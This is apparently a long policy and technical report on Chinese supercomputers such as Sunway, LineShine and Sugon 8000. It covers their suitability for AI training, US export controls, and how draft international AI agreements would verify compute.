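A complete training run would have needed only part of the machine. OpenAI trained its own 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which works out to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speed per node that BaGuaLu reached, 1,000 nodes could do that in about 11 days. So the researchers probably had enough computing power to publish a finished model of this size. They were studying how to make the chip faster, which requires only a few training steps.

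### Did supercomputers cut training costs by 82 percent?

Zheng Weimin, one of BaGuaLu's developers, made a much stronger claim at a conference in July 2024. Zheng said that in demonstrations with two language models, Llama-7B and Baichuan, training on a supercomputer cost about 82 percent less than on Nvidia clusters. Sun (2024), *China's AI Chip Ecosystem Needs Improvement*, reports the claim but doesn't name the machine, define the cost or mention a completed run. There seems to be no public paper on the demonstrations.

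The machine may not have been a Sunway. Zheng was talking about China's 14 national supercomputing centres, whose machines are often idle, and several of the centres use other designs. That April, Zheng had made the same general case for supercomputers to Ma and Yang (2024), in *China uses supercomputer for AI training amid US curbs on Nvidia chips*. The article was datelined Beijing and Tianjin, and Tianjin's national centre has machines unrelated to Sunway.

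A team can make this kind of cost comparison without a finished model. It can time a few steps, multiply by the number of steps in a full run and apply a price per node-hour, which mostly determines the result.

If this was the new Sunway machine, the price must have been extremely low. At BaGuaLu's best speed, about 32 nodes do the work of one well-used H100. If an H100 rents for $2 per hour, the 32 nodes could cost only 36 cents per hour, or about 1.1 cents each, to be 82 percent cheaper. At the estimated 375 watts per node, that would cover only electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is considerably less than Chinese industrial users normally pay.

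Nvidia chips may have cost more than this in China, where Zheng described them as hard to obtain and much more expensive. At $5 per hour, the Sunway price could just about cover the electricity. The 82 percent figure most likely reflects a price that included little or nothing for the hardware, which the state had already bought and which would otherwise have been idle. A university offered cheap machine time does save money this way, but the saving would not apply to a government deciding whether to build another such machine for AI.

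The figure may also leave out the cost of programming. At a conference on 31 October 2026, Zheng argued that a chip's purchase price is not its real cost of use, because adapting and maintaining software can cancel out the savings from cheap hardware (张晓慧, *国产算力不能只看芯片，软件生态也是关键*, 2026). By that standard, the cost of training on a Sunway should include a share of the work on BaGuaLu's 60,000-line operator library or its equivalent. In 2024, Zheng suggested that customers would accept a domestic chip with 60 percent of a foreign chip's performance if its software was good, but would reject one with 120 percent if its software was bad.

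### Training a network on 37 million cores

Chinese researchers used 37 million cores, nearly the whole machine, to train a neural network for quantum chemistry in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores*. At 384 computing cores per node, that is about 96,000 nodes, as many as in BaGuaLu's largest tests.

The network represents a molecule's wavefunction, which determines how likely each arrangement of its electrons is. The researchers modelled a system with 120 spin orbitals, each of which can hold one electron or none. That allows up to 2^120, or about 10^36, arrangements, which is far too many to list, so the program draws a sample of them from the network. It calculates an energy for each arrangement in the sample, adjusts the network so that its predictions come closer to the molecule's true energy pattern, and then repeats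 the process with a new sample.

Training a language model generally requires moving more data. The chemistry program generates its own examples, so it doesn't need to read trillions of tokens from storage. Much of its work is calculating energies, which different nodes can do for different arrangements without exchanging much data. Networks of this kind are also usually tiny compared with language models, so averaging their gradients takes little communication. BaGuaLu's models need All-to-All exchanges as well as gradient averaging.

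The main difficulty in the chemistry program was that some arrangements take longer to process than others, so the researchers wrote a load-balancing method to keep cores from waiting. They also had the managing cores coordinate between nodes while the computing cores did the calculations. The program achieved 92 percent of ideal strong scaling, compared with 71 to 78 percent for BaGuaLu. That is impressive for so many cores, but even a program that reaches only 1 percent of peak speed on each node can scale almost perfectly. Tom's Hardware gives no utilisation figure and considers it impossible to tell whether the machine is an efficient choice for this research.

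### Could AI write the missing software?

If programming is the main obstacle, AI models that write code might remove it. In *CodegenBench*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 20 routines for Sunway processors, including operations used in machine learning. They ran the code on TaihuLight, whose older chip has the same division between managing and computing cores. For comparison, they set the same 20 tasks for Kunpeng, a Chinese processor that uses the widely used Arm instruction set. The table gives the share of tasks the models solved correctly.

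| Model | Sunway, one attempt | Sunway, five attempts | Kunpeng, one attempt | Kunpeng, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 22% | 35% | 14% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 15% | 49% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Four other models | 0% | 0% | 0–21% | 0–50% |

Li and colleagues conclude that automatic porting to Sunway is impractical, and blame the shortage of public example code. The results for Opus 4.7 fit that explanation. Four extra attempts raised its score by only two percentage points, so it seems to have solved about half the tasks reliably and lacked some of the knowledge needed for the rest.

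Correct code may also be slow. Ninety percent of Opus 4.7's correct Sunway programs ran faster than the reference version, but that version was unoptimized. Li and colleagues also compared the model's code for standard matrix and vector operations on Kunpeng with a hand-tuned library, and only 32 percent of the correct programs were faster than the library. The gap between the model's code and hand-tuned code could be very large on a Sunway chip, where the choice of transfer method can change memory speed a thousandfold.

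Still, the benchmark probably underestimates what a well-equipped team could do today. All nine models date from May 2026 or earlier, and later ones are better at programming. Li and colleagues left out OpenAI's and Google's models and describe no step in which a model sees its errors and fixes the code. The shortage of public examples is also a much smaller problem for Sunway's own engineers, who could give a model internal manuals, thousands of lines of working code and a machine to test on. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, too few to predict how much that would help.

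### The Sunway AI card

Sunway's developers have also produced an AI accelerator card that plugs into an ordinary server. *SW-IntraCC* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes its processor, which has one managing core and four core groups of 32 computing cores each. Each group has about 15 GB of high-bandwidth memory, a type of stacked memory much faster than the DDR4 in the new Sunway machine, or 60 GB per card. Several of the developers work at NRCPC or at a state laboratory in Wuxi.

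Zhao and colleagues discuss training LLaMA-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, on 128 cards in 16 servers. Each server holds five layers, with a copy on each of its eight cards. The cards process different texts, and the four core groups in each card split each layer's matrices. At 16 bytes per parameter, five layers would need about 70 GB of memory, more than the card has. The program would therefore have to divide the optimizer's data among the eight cards, as ParO does in BaGuaLu.

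Communication takes up more than 20 percent of the time in this setup. The four groups inside each card exchange 240 GB at every training step, at 34 to 55 GB/s, although the ring connecting them can carry 100 GB/s. One reason is that the server has to start and synchronize every exchange in three rounds. Another is that the same DMA circuits move data between groups and load data for calculations, so the cores can't compute while they communicate.

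The team addressed this with a region of memory that all four groups can read and write through the ring. Each group writes its data there once and then reads what the others wrote. In tests, this made one common type of exchange up to 2.15 times as fast, although the gain shrank with more data. Merging the exchanges with the calculations before and after them let up to 59 percent of the remaining communication time overlap with calculation.

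These tests used a single card. For the 128-card setup, Zhao and colleagues estimate that their method would cut the time for training on 2 trillion tokens from 34.9 days to 21.6. These figures cover only the communication inside the cards, not the whole run. Exchanging 240 GB at the measured speeds takes 5.7 seconds, almost exactly the time per step that corresponds to the 34.9-day total.

The whole run would take much longer than those 34.9 days. If they were 20 percent of the total, the run would last about 175 days and each card would have to sustain about 435 TFLOPS, which is hard to believe because it is more than an H100 delivers at 40 percent of its peak. The 20 percent probably also includes communication between cards and servers, so the total could be far more than 175 days. The paper has no loss curve or finished model from the 128 cards.

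The card's documented practical use is running already-trained models. In *SW-Inf*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) mention various deployments of this kind outside large data centres. With their software, the card processed 15 percent more than an Nvidia V100S running vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The V100S dates from 2019, and Shen and colleagues note that it has more memory bandwidth than the Sunway card.

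The T100, a commercial card from the Chinese company Tecorigin, probably belongs to the same line. Its software is called SDAA, according to GMT8 Press' *The Tai Chu Yuanqi completed the Zhifu GLM-5.0 and the Ali Qianwen* (2026). The software that controls the Sunway card has the same name, which two unrelated products are unlikely to share. However, GMT8 Press describes the T100 as Tecorigin's own development, and none of these sources says that the two cards use the same processor. In February 2026, Tecorigin adapted two large Chinese models to the T100, one of them with 397 billion parameters. The announcement doesn't mention training either model.

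### Large-model training on other Chinese chips

Chinese organisations can now train large language models on domestic hardware that is better suited to the task than Sunway. In June 2026, a team in Shenzhen that included Huawei reported further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a cluster of roughly a thousand Huawei Ascend 910C chips (快科技, *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练*, 2026). The training ran for more than 1,500 steps at 34.9 percent utilisation. BaGuaLu trained its similarly large model for 500 steps, and its best utilisation was 22 percent.

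At 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps take only about 11 hours, and DeepSeek had already done the pretraining, which takes far more computation. But the Shenzhen team started from a useful model and measured improvements on practical tasks. No one has reported doing that with a large language model on the new Sunway machine. Much larger clusters of domestic AI chips are also appearing, including a 100,000-card system that Sugon exhibited in July (China Daily, *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power*, 2026). A Chinese AI company with access to such clusters would have little reason to rewrite its software for the SW26010-Pro.

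## Can export controls stop China from building such machines?

American export controls have not stopped China from building exascale supercomputers. The United States began restricting sales to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, and by 2026 several of the organisations it had targeted were running or supplying some of the world's fastest machines. The controls have more effect on which parts these machines contain, how much electricity they use and how many China can build.

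### What the American rules block

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Anyone sending a listed organisation an item subject to American export rules needs a licence, even from outside the United States. The rules cover American goods, software and technical information, and some foreign products that contain or depend on them. For Chinese supercomputing bodies, the department's default is to refuse a licence. The table summarises its official notices.

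| Date | Target | What the measure blocks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | The National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | American processors and other parts for the Tianhe machines |
| June 2019 | Sugon, the chip designer Hygon and two related companies, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | American parts, software and chip designs |
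| April 2021 | The centres in Wuxi, Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, and the chip designers Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | The same items for these seven bodies |
| October 2022 | Any supercomputer in China above a set speed, and Chinese factories making advanced chips | Foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and American chipmaking tools |

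The 2015 notice linked the Tianhe machines to work on nuclear explosives. It stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, so the university designed its own accelerator. A later version went into Tianhe-3, which, according to Morgan, reached perhaps 1.57 EFLOPS on HPL. The 2019 listing ended the transfer of processor designs from the American company AMD to a joint venture with Hygon, but Hygon kept developing the designs it already had.

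The 2021 listing probably came too late to affect the new Sunway machine. It took effect on 8 April, and the full machine was rumoured to be running in March. According to The Next Platform, Sunway's developers had also been making their own processors since 2006, nine years before the first of these listings.

The early listings did not normally apply to chips that a foreign factory made to a listed customer's design, so a Chinese designer could still have its chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The October 2022 rule closed this gap for 28 listed bodies, including every one in the table. It requires a licence for foreign-made chips if their production depends on certain American tools or software, as nearly all advanced production does.

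The same rule restricts supplies for any Chinese supercomputer, even if its owner is not on the list. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak performance of at least 100 PFLOPS at 64 bits, or 200 PFLOPS at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). If the new Sunway machine has 1,024 nodes per cabinet, as TaihuLight does, seven cabinets are enough to meet the 64-bit threshold.

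In December 2024 the department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, but in January 2026 it began to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. That relaxation did not remove the supercomputing bodies from the Entity List, so a Chinese AI company might get American chips legally while the Wuxi centre can't.

### Is the Sunway chip sanction-proof?

The instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can execute, is the part of the design least vulnerable to export controls. The Next Platform describes Sunway's as "inspired" by the instruction set of the Alpha 21164, an American processor from the 1990s, though the design has presumably changed a great deal since. There is probably no licence that a foreign company could withdraw. LineShine is more exposed in principle, because its instruction set belongs to the British company Arm. But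 a designer who already has the documentation can keep using it, and would mainly lose access to later improvements.

Engineers also need specialised software to lay out billions of transistors and check the circuits before production. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA supply most of it and do much of their development in the United States. A listed designer can't legally buy their products or updates, but copies it has already installed may keep working, and Chinese suppliers offer replacements for some steps. Old software is less of a handicap for designing a 14-nanometre (nm) chip than for one made on the newest process. In May 2025 the United States halted sales of this software to other Chinese customers too, but it lifted this wider ban in July.

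The factory is harder to replace. The Next Platform states, without giving a source, that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces the SW26010-Pro on a 14 nm process and made the older SW26010 at 28 nm. These figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, and a lower number generally means smaller, more efficient transistors.

The claim about the newer chip is plausible. SMIC started volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, more than a year before the machine is thought to have started up. The SW26010-Pro has 50 percent more cores than its predecessor, vector units twice as wide and a clock about 55 percent faster. These improvements would be difficult at 28 nm without a steep rise in power, so they point to a newer process, but they don't identify the factory. The Shanghai centre that designed the older chip could legally have ordered from TSMC until at least April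 2021. SMIC is still the better guess, because a programme meant to avoid foreign suppliers had good reason to use a Chinese factory.

Stronger evidence would require taking a chip apart. TechInsights, a company that does this commercially, used electron microscopes to examine another Chinese processor. Its *Loongson 3A6000 CPU Advanced CMOS Process Analysis* concludes that SMIC likely made the chip at 12 nm. Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of the SW26010-Pro, which is not on general sale.

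Unverified claims about Chinese chips have been wrong before. Rumours held that Huawei's Kirin X90 laptop chip came from a new 5 nm process at SMIC, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) identified the process as 7 nm. New products can also contain old foreign stock. An earlier Huawei laptop chip was rumoured to be SMIC's work too, but TSMC had made it in 2020, before losing permission to supply Huawei.

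Even if SMIC made the Sunway chip, it would have needed foreign equipment to do so. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced ones. American and Japanese companies supply many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers. A chip can therefore be designed entirely in China and made in a Chinese factory that could not have opened without these suppliers.

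Controls on chipmaking tools work slowly because tools already installed keep running. The United States added SMIC to its Entity List in December 2020, but the presumption that export licences would be refused then applied only to items needed specifically to make chips at 10 nm and below. The October 2022 rule extended the restrictions to factories making advanced logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, and barred Americans from supporting that production without a licence. By then SMIC had been producing at 14 nm for almost three years. The restrictions can still make it harder to get spare parts, repair equipment and expand production.

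The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). American and Dutch restrictions prevent SMIC from buying them, as PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* explains. Older machines can make 14 nm chips without EUV by exposing some layers more than once. The same approach works at 7 nm, but it takes more steps, which raises costs and creates more opportunities for defects.

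One supercomputer also takes up little factory capacity. If the SW26010-Pro measures 500 square millimetres, which is only a guess, about 110 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. If half of them work, the 107,520 processors in the machine require about 2,000 wafers. Even a small production line can make thousands of wafers per month, so a limit on SMIC's expansion would not stop China from building one machine of this kind.

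### Why ordinary memory is easier to get

Several companies make the DDR4 memory that the new Sunway machine uses, including CXMT in China, and buyers can store it for years. The machine needs more than 10 million GB of it, but the memory comes on separate modules, so the chip factory doesn't have to integrate it with the processor. The manufacturer of the machine's modules is not public. CXMT's factories rely on foreign tools, but DDR4 is still much harder to cut off.

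High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is harder to make. Thousands of vertical connections link the chips in each stack, and the manufacturer has to package the stacks right next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production, so export controls have few suppliers to target. The American restrictions of December 2024 applied to all HBM then in production, including stacks made in South Korea with American technology.

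AI accelerators need HBM because they compute so quickly. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* gives the accelerators in CNIS, a Chinese supercomputer with 45,056 of them, a 16-bit peak of 470 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s). To reach that peak, each accelerator must perform about 260 FLOP for every byte it fetches from memory. If it had only the bandwidth of a Sunway node's DDR4, it would have to perform more than 1,500 FLOP per byte. The SW26010-Pro can use DDR4 because it is slow at 16-bit arithmetic, so the design choice that protects it from sanctions also limits its value for AI.

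The network is less vulnerable to export controls. The Next Platform suspects that the new Sunway machine's network is a modified form of InfiniBand, the foreign technology that TaihuLight's network drew on. *TensorMD* describes the current network chips as Chinese-developed, so a link to InfiniBand would not necessarily mean that the operators still import them. Network chips also don't need HBM, and a designer can compensate for slower ones by using more links. Dongarra notes that only one of the four switch layers in LineShine's network uses optical connections, which reduces the number of specialised optical parts it needs.

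### What an older process costs

Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a chip. A designer limited to an older process has to use more chips to reach the same speed, and every extra chip needs memory, power and a network connection. The table shows how many processors of each type would supply a peak 16-bit speed of 1 EFLOPS.

| Processor | Process | 16-bit peak | Processors per EFLOPS | Their power |
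|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro | 14 nm (reported) | 55.3 TFLOPS | 18,100 | 6.8 MW |
| LX2 (LineShine) | Undisclosed | 241 TFLOPS | 4,150 | 2.9 MW |
| CNIS accelerator | Undisclosed | 470 TFLOPS | 2,130 | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 TFLOPS | 8,000 | 2.4 MW |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 4 nm class | 989 TFLOPS | 1,010 | 0.7 MW |

The Sunway figure uses the uncertain estimate of 375 watts for a whole node, while the others include only the processors. The old process is only part of the reason for the gap. TSMC made the V100 on a process of roughly the same generation as SMIC's 14 nm, yet the V100 has more than twice the Sunway chip's 16-bit peak because Nvidia gave it dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. Better design could make a 14 nm Chinese chip considerably more useful for AI, although the chip would then also need faster memory.

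A government can afford the electricity for one inefficient machine. Running the new Sunway machine continuously at 35 MW would use about 307 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly $25 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Morgan argues that China accepts the heat, floor space and presumably high cost of its exascale machines so that it can design aircraft and nuclear weapons without waiting for American chips. An AI company that has to train and serve models at a competitive price is much less able to afford such inefficiency.

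### LineShine

LineShine is a better test of the controls than the new Sunway machine because its developers began later. According to Dongarra, hardware development began in 2023, after the 2022 rule took effect and two years after the Shenzhen centre was added to the Entity List. *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* (Ling, 2026) quotes the centre's deputy director, Huang Xiaohui, as saying that the full system was running by the end of 2025. With almost no legal access to American technology, the centre took about three years to build the machine that now leads the TOP500.

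The machine has no separate accelerators. Each node contains two LX2 processors with 304 Arm cores each, and the cores have their own matrix-multiplication circuits. Each LX2 has 32 GB of HBM, which runs at about 4 TB/s, and 256 GB of slower DDR5. The machine reached 2.198 EFLOPS on HPL using 13,789,440 cores, or 22,680 nodes. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the brain, gives the same node count. Ling reports about 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets, or roughly 23,500 nodes, so the extra nodes may have been spares or later additions.

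The 22,680 LineShine nodes each have a 16-bit peak of 482.4 TFLOPS, for a total of 10.9 EFLOPS. This is 1.8 times the peak of all 107,520 nodes of the new Sunway machine. LineShine's advantage is larger when memory speed matters. On the HPCG benchmark, it reached 22.0 PFLOPS, compared with 5.91 PFLOPS for the Sunway machine.

The published AI training on LineShine is for scientific models. The image-compression model averaged 1.54 EFLOPS and reached a maximum of 2.16 EFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware. The team that used CNIS also ran its model, which predicts the forces between atoms, on 20,480 LineShine nodes. The largest version of that model has 11.5 billion parameters and reached 1.2 EFLOPS at FP32, or 24 percent of peak. The calculation needs 32-bit precision, so the faster 16-bit arithmetic was of little use.

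That project also shows how much programming the machine needs. By optimising its software for LineShine, the team cut the time for a training step on an eighth of the machine from 40.7 seconds to 8.1. Much of the gain came from moving data into the small HBM before the cores needed it. The team fully trained only the smallest version of the model, with 1.09 billion parameters, and used the two larger ones to measure speed. No one appears to have published a large language model trained on LineShine.

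The claim that LineShine is fully domestic is hard to check. Ling quotes Huang as saying that it had achieved full-stack independence, from hardware to core software. Popa (2026), in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, calls the machine a direct answer to American controls. It is well established that LineShine uses no Nvidia, AMD or Intel processors, but that doesn't show who made the LX2. Dongarra writes that the manufacturer and process are not stated, and Jon Peddie Research notes that the TOP500 entry doesn't name a chip vendor. Morgan says the Shenzhen centre designed the processor with Huawei, while Tom's Hardware treats Huawei's role as one of several possibilities.

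SMIC is the obvious candidate to have manufactured the LX2. TSMC has not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020, and the 2022 rule restricts foreign production for the Shenzhen centre. Huawei moved its phone chips to SMIC's 7 nm N+2 process in 2023, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. SMIC's newer N+3 process is closer to the 7 or 6 nm generation than to 5 nm, as Shilov explains in an article on a later Huawei chip. So if SMIC made the LX2, it probably used a process comparable to what TSMC offered around 2018 to 2020.

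The source of the HBM is also unknown. Each LX2 has eight stacks of only 4 GB, whereas an H100 has five of 16 GB. Smaller stacks are easier to make, which would be consistent with a new Chinese supplier, but the designers may instead have wanted more bandwidth from a limited amount of memory. Chinese companies also bought large amounts of foreign HBM before the restrictions of December 2024. The 22,680 nodes contain about 1.45 million GB of HBM, as much as 18,000 H100s, so a stockpile could plausibly have supplied the whole machine. If it did, LineShine shows that China could design around the controls, but not that it could easily build ten more such machines.

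### Sugon 8000

Going by its developers' account, Sugon 8000 is much more promising for AI. Sugon declared it complete on 10 July 2026 and described it as China's first fully domestic cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (Chen, 2026) names Hygon as one supplier of its chips and reports that Sugon developed the network and storage. The United States put both Sugon and Hygon on the Entity List in 2019.

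The announcement and most reports don't give a speed in FLOPS, but Sugon's earlier scaleX cluster offers a clue. It has 10,240 cards and a total of more than 5 EFLOPS, or about 490 TFLOPS per card, according to Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster*. Pandaily doesn't give the precision, but the figure is close to the 16-bit peak of 470 TFLOPS for the accelerators in CNIS.

CNIS may be a Sugon machine. Its network resembles InfiniBand, as Sugon's does, and its software environment is compatible with AMD's, which would fit Hygon's history with AMD. Guangming Tan, one of the researchers who trained the atomic model on CNIS, also commented on the launch of Sugon 8000 in *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (Mao and Liang, 2026). These links make CNIS's accelerator a reasonable stand-in for Sugon 8000's, though they don't prove that CNIS is an early or partial version of that machine.

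With 100,000 cards at 470 TFLOPS each, Sugon 8000 would have a 16-bit peak of 47 EFLOPS. The table compares it with the two other machines.

| | New Sunway machine | LineShine | Sugon 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors or cards | 107,520 | 45,360 | 100,000 (announced) |
| 16-bit peak | 5.9 EFLOPS | 10.9 EFLOPS | About 47 EFLOPS (estimate) |
| Relative to Sunway | 1 | 1.8 | About 8 |
| Main memory | DDR4 | HBM and DDR5 | Probably HBM |
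| Published average training speed, 16-bit | 1.18 EFLOPS | 1.54 EFLOPS | None found |

Most of the measured results come from science. In September, Sugon and a Chinese weather centre announced that the system had calculated a 10-day global forecast in less than an hour, on a grid with about 5-kilometre spacing (Xinhua, *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour*, 2026). The forecast is an impressive test of communication and storage, but the result can't be converted into a training speed.

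The evidence that programs use the whole machine has improved since the launch. In July, Chen reported that more than 70 applications had scaled to 10,000 cards, a tenth of the announced total. Wang and Ma (2026) reported in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that more than 20 applications were running on the full system by October. They also describe the cluster as "capable of supporting" over 100,000 cards, which leaves some doubt about how many are installed.

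People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026) reports that the system was fully loaded within its first week and handled more than 150,000 jobs on an average day. Even if all 100,000 cards were busy around the clock, the average job used at most 16 card-hours. The workload could include a few large jobs, but the figures mostly describe a shared service with many small users and are not evidence of a frontier-scale training run.

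If the cards work together as well as Sugon claims, the scale would still matter a great deal. At 30 percent utilisation, a peak of 47 EFLOPS would give 14 EFLOPS of useful speed, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 82 days, compared with 2.7 years on the new Sunway machine. The 30 percent is an assumption, though the team in Shenzhen reached 34.9 percent with a much smaller cluster of Huawei chips. On CNIS, the atomic model reached 35.5 percent of the FP32 peak across all 45,056 accelerators, so high utilisation at large scale is at least possible for some models.

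Sugon's claim to domestic production has the same weakness as LineShine's. People's Daily says that everything from core components to the finished system is domestic. Mao and Liang write only that the chips, computing system, storage and network are of domestic design (国产设计). A chip designed in China can still be made in a foreign factory or use imported HBM. If each card has 64 GB of HBM, as in CNIS, the cluster needs 6.4 million GB, more than four times as much as LineShine.

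### Do the controls still limit volume?

The strongest argument for the controls is that they limit the total computing power China can install, even if they can't stop it from building individual machines. People's Daily reports that the National Supercomputing Internet, a network that shares computing capacity across China, connects more than 250,000 accelerator cards. Even if every card were as fast as those in CNIS, 250,000 of them would have a combined 16-bit peak of about 118 EFLOPS. That is between a quarter and a half of the reported peak of xAI's Colossus, depending on the precision used for the Colossus figure. The comparison leaves out the chips that Chinese AI companies have outside this network and the many other clusters that American companies have.

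In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions of faster ones. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and his estimate is now more than a year old, but even if Huawei made several times as many chips, it would still be far behind Nvidia.

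The TOP500 is a much weaker guide because Chinese operators don't submit all their large machines, as the new Sunway machine shows. In the November 2026 list, China had 18 systems and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua.

Closing the gap with chips like the SW26010-Pro would be extremely wasteful. Matching the 16-bit peak of 100,000 H100s would take 1.8 million SW26010-Pros, enough for about 17 machines the size of the new Sunway machine, and roughly 670 MW of power. The wafers might be available, because 14 nm production is relatively mature, but few organisations would want to pay for the buildings, networks and electricity when about 210,000 newer Chinese accelerator cards can do the same work.

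Those accelerators, however, need advanced factory capacity, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and difficult packaging, which are the supplies that the controls restrict most effectively. A shortage of any one can hold up production. Some of the existing stock may also contain chips made abroad. In October 2024 a teardown found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, even though TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. China can't count on repeating such purchases, so past output may overstate what its own factories can sustain.

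Critics of the controls can reply that a national total is the wrong measure for a government with one important project. The government could reserve a 100,000-card cluster for a few months and make other users wait. A supercomputer needs few enough chips that China could build one even when production is poor. LineShine's 45,360 processors contain 90,720 large computing chips. If each chip measures 600 square millimetres and only a fifth of the chips on each wafer work, making them would require only about 5,000 wafers.

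China also plans to build more of these machines. At the launch of Sugon 8000, Sugon agreed with a Beijing research institute to develop and build a second system of the same size. The export controls may have encouraged such investment by giving Chinese chip designers customers who had no legal foreign alternative. How much the controls contributed is hard to determine, because China began developing its own processors and exascale machines before the restrictions of 2021 and 2022.

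The controls therefore seem to delay China mainly in the number and efficiency of its AI chips. The length of the delay depends largely on HBM. CXMT has been developing its own, but it is unclear how much it can make. If it can supply several million gigabytes a year, China could build clusters like Sugon 8000 regularly, and factory capacity at 7 nm would become the more important limit. If it can't, each new cluster will deplete a stockpile that the controls make hard to replace.

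## Could such a machine hide a training run from an international agreement?

No international agreement limiting AI training is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and most depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. The new Sunway machine would be hard to hide physically, but foreign suppliers have no sales records for its processors, and some proposed rules would not count them at all. A state could then keep a training run secret from the other parties without having to hide the machine.

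### How an agreement would count computing power

Most of the draft agreements limit the training compute of a single run. Outsiders can't observe that directly, so a verifier starts with the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a scheme that later proposals draw on. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how the training led to those copies. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. The scheme covers specialised machine-learning chips but not consumer devices.

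*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. To find existing chips, the parties would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites.

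*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI draft with seven other proposals. These include a catalogue of mechanisms by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many of the eight proposals include each main measure and how that measure would apply to the new Sunway machine.

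| Measure | Proposals | Effect on the new Sunway machine |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 | Covers it only if its processors count as AI chips |
| Inspectors at computing sites | 7 | Could check its jobs if the site falls under the agreement |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 | Covers it only if its processors count as AI chips |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Reveals the building and its cooling equipment |
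| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 | Reveals a large, steady load |
| Inspections of chip factories | 3 | Could reveal how many processors China makes |

Records from foreign companies would be of little use in finding a Sunway machine. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the SW26010-Pro is a Chinese design in a Chinese state machine, so a verifier could not find it through Nvidia sales or American export licences.

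The processor also avoids the bottlenecks that make AI chips easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence in production monitoring on the small number of companies that offer the most advanced chipmaking and packaging, HBM and EUV lithography machines. If SMIC made the SW26010-Pro at 14 nm, as The Next Platform reported, production needed none of these. The parties would have to put inspectors in the Chinese factory to count processors that nobody had labelled as AI chips.

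### Is the Sunway processor an AI chip?

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues had to settle this question when compiling a dataset of about 500 machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). For unfamiliar chips, they looked for four features: support for number formats common in AI training, such as FP16; dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication; HBM or similarly fast memory; and prior use in training a model that Epoch AI lists as notable.

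The SW26010-Pro supports FP16 but appears to lack matrix circuits, since its vector units account for all of its peak 16-bit performance. Its DDR4 memory is also slow. Whether it has been used to train a notable model depends on whether BaGuaLu's 500-step run counts.

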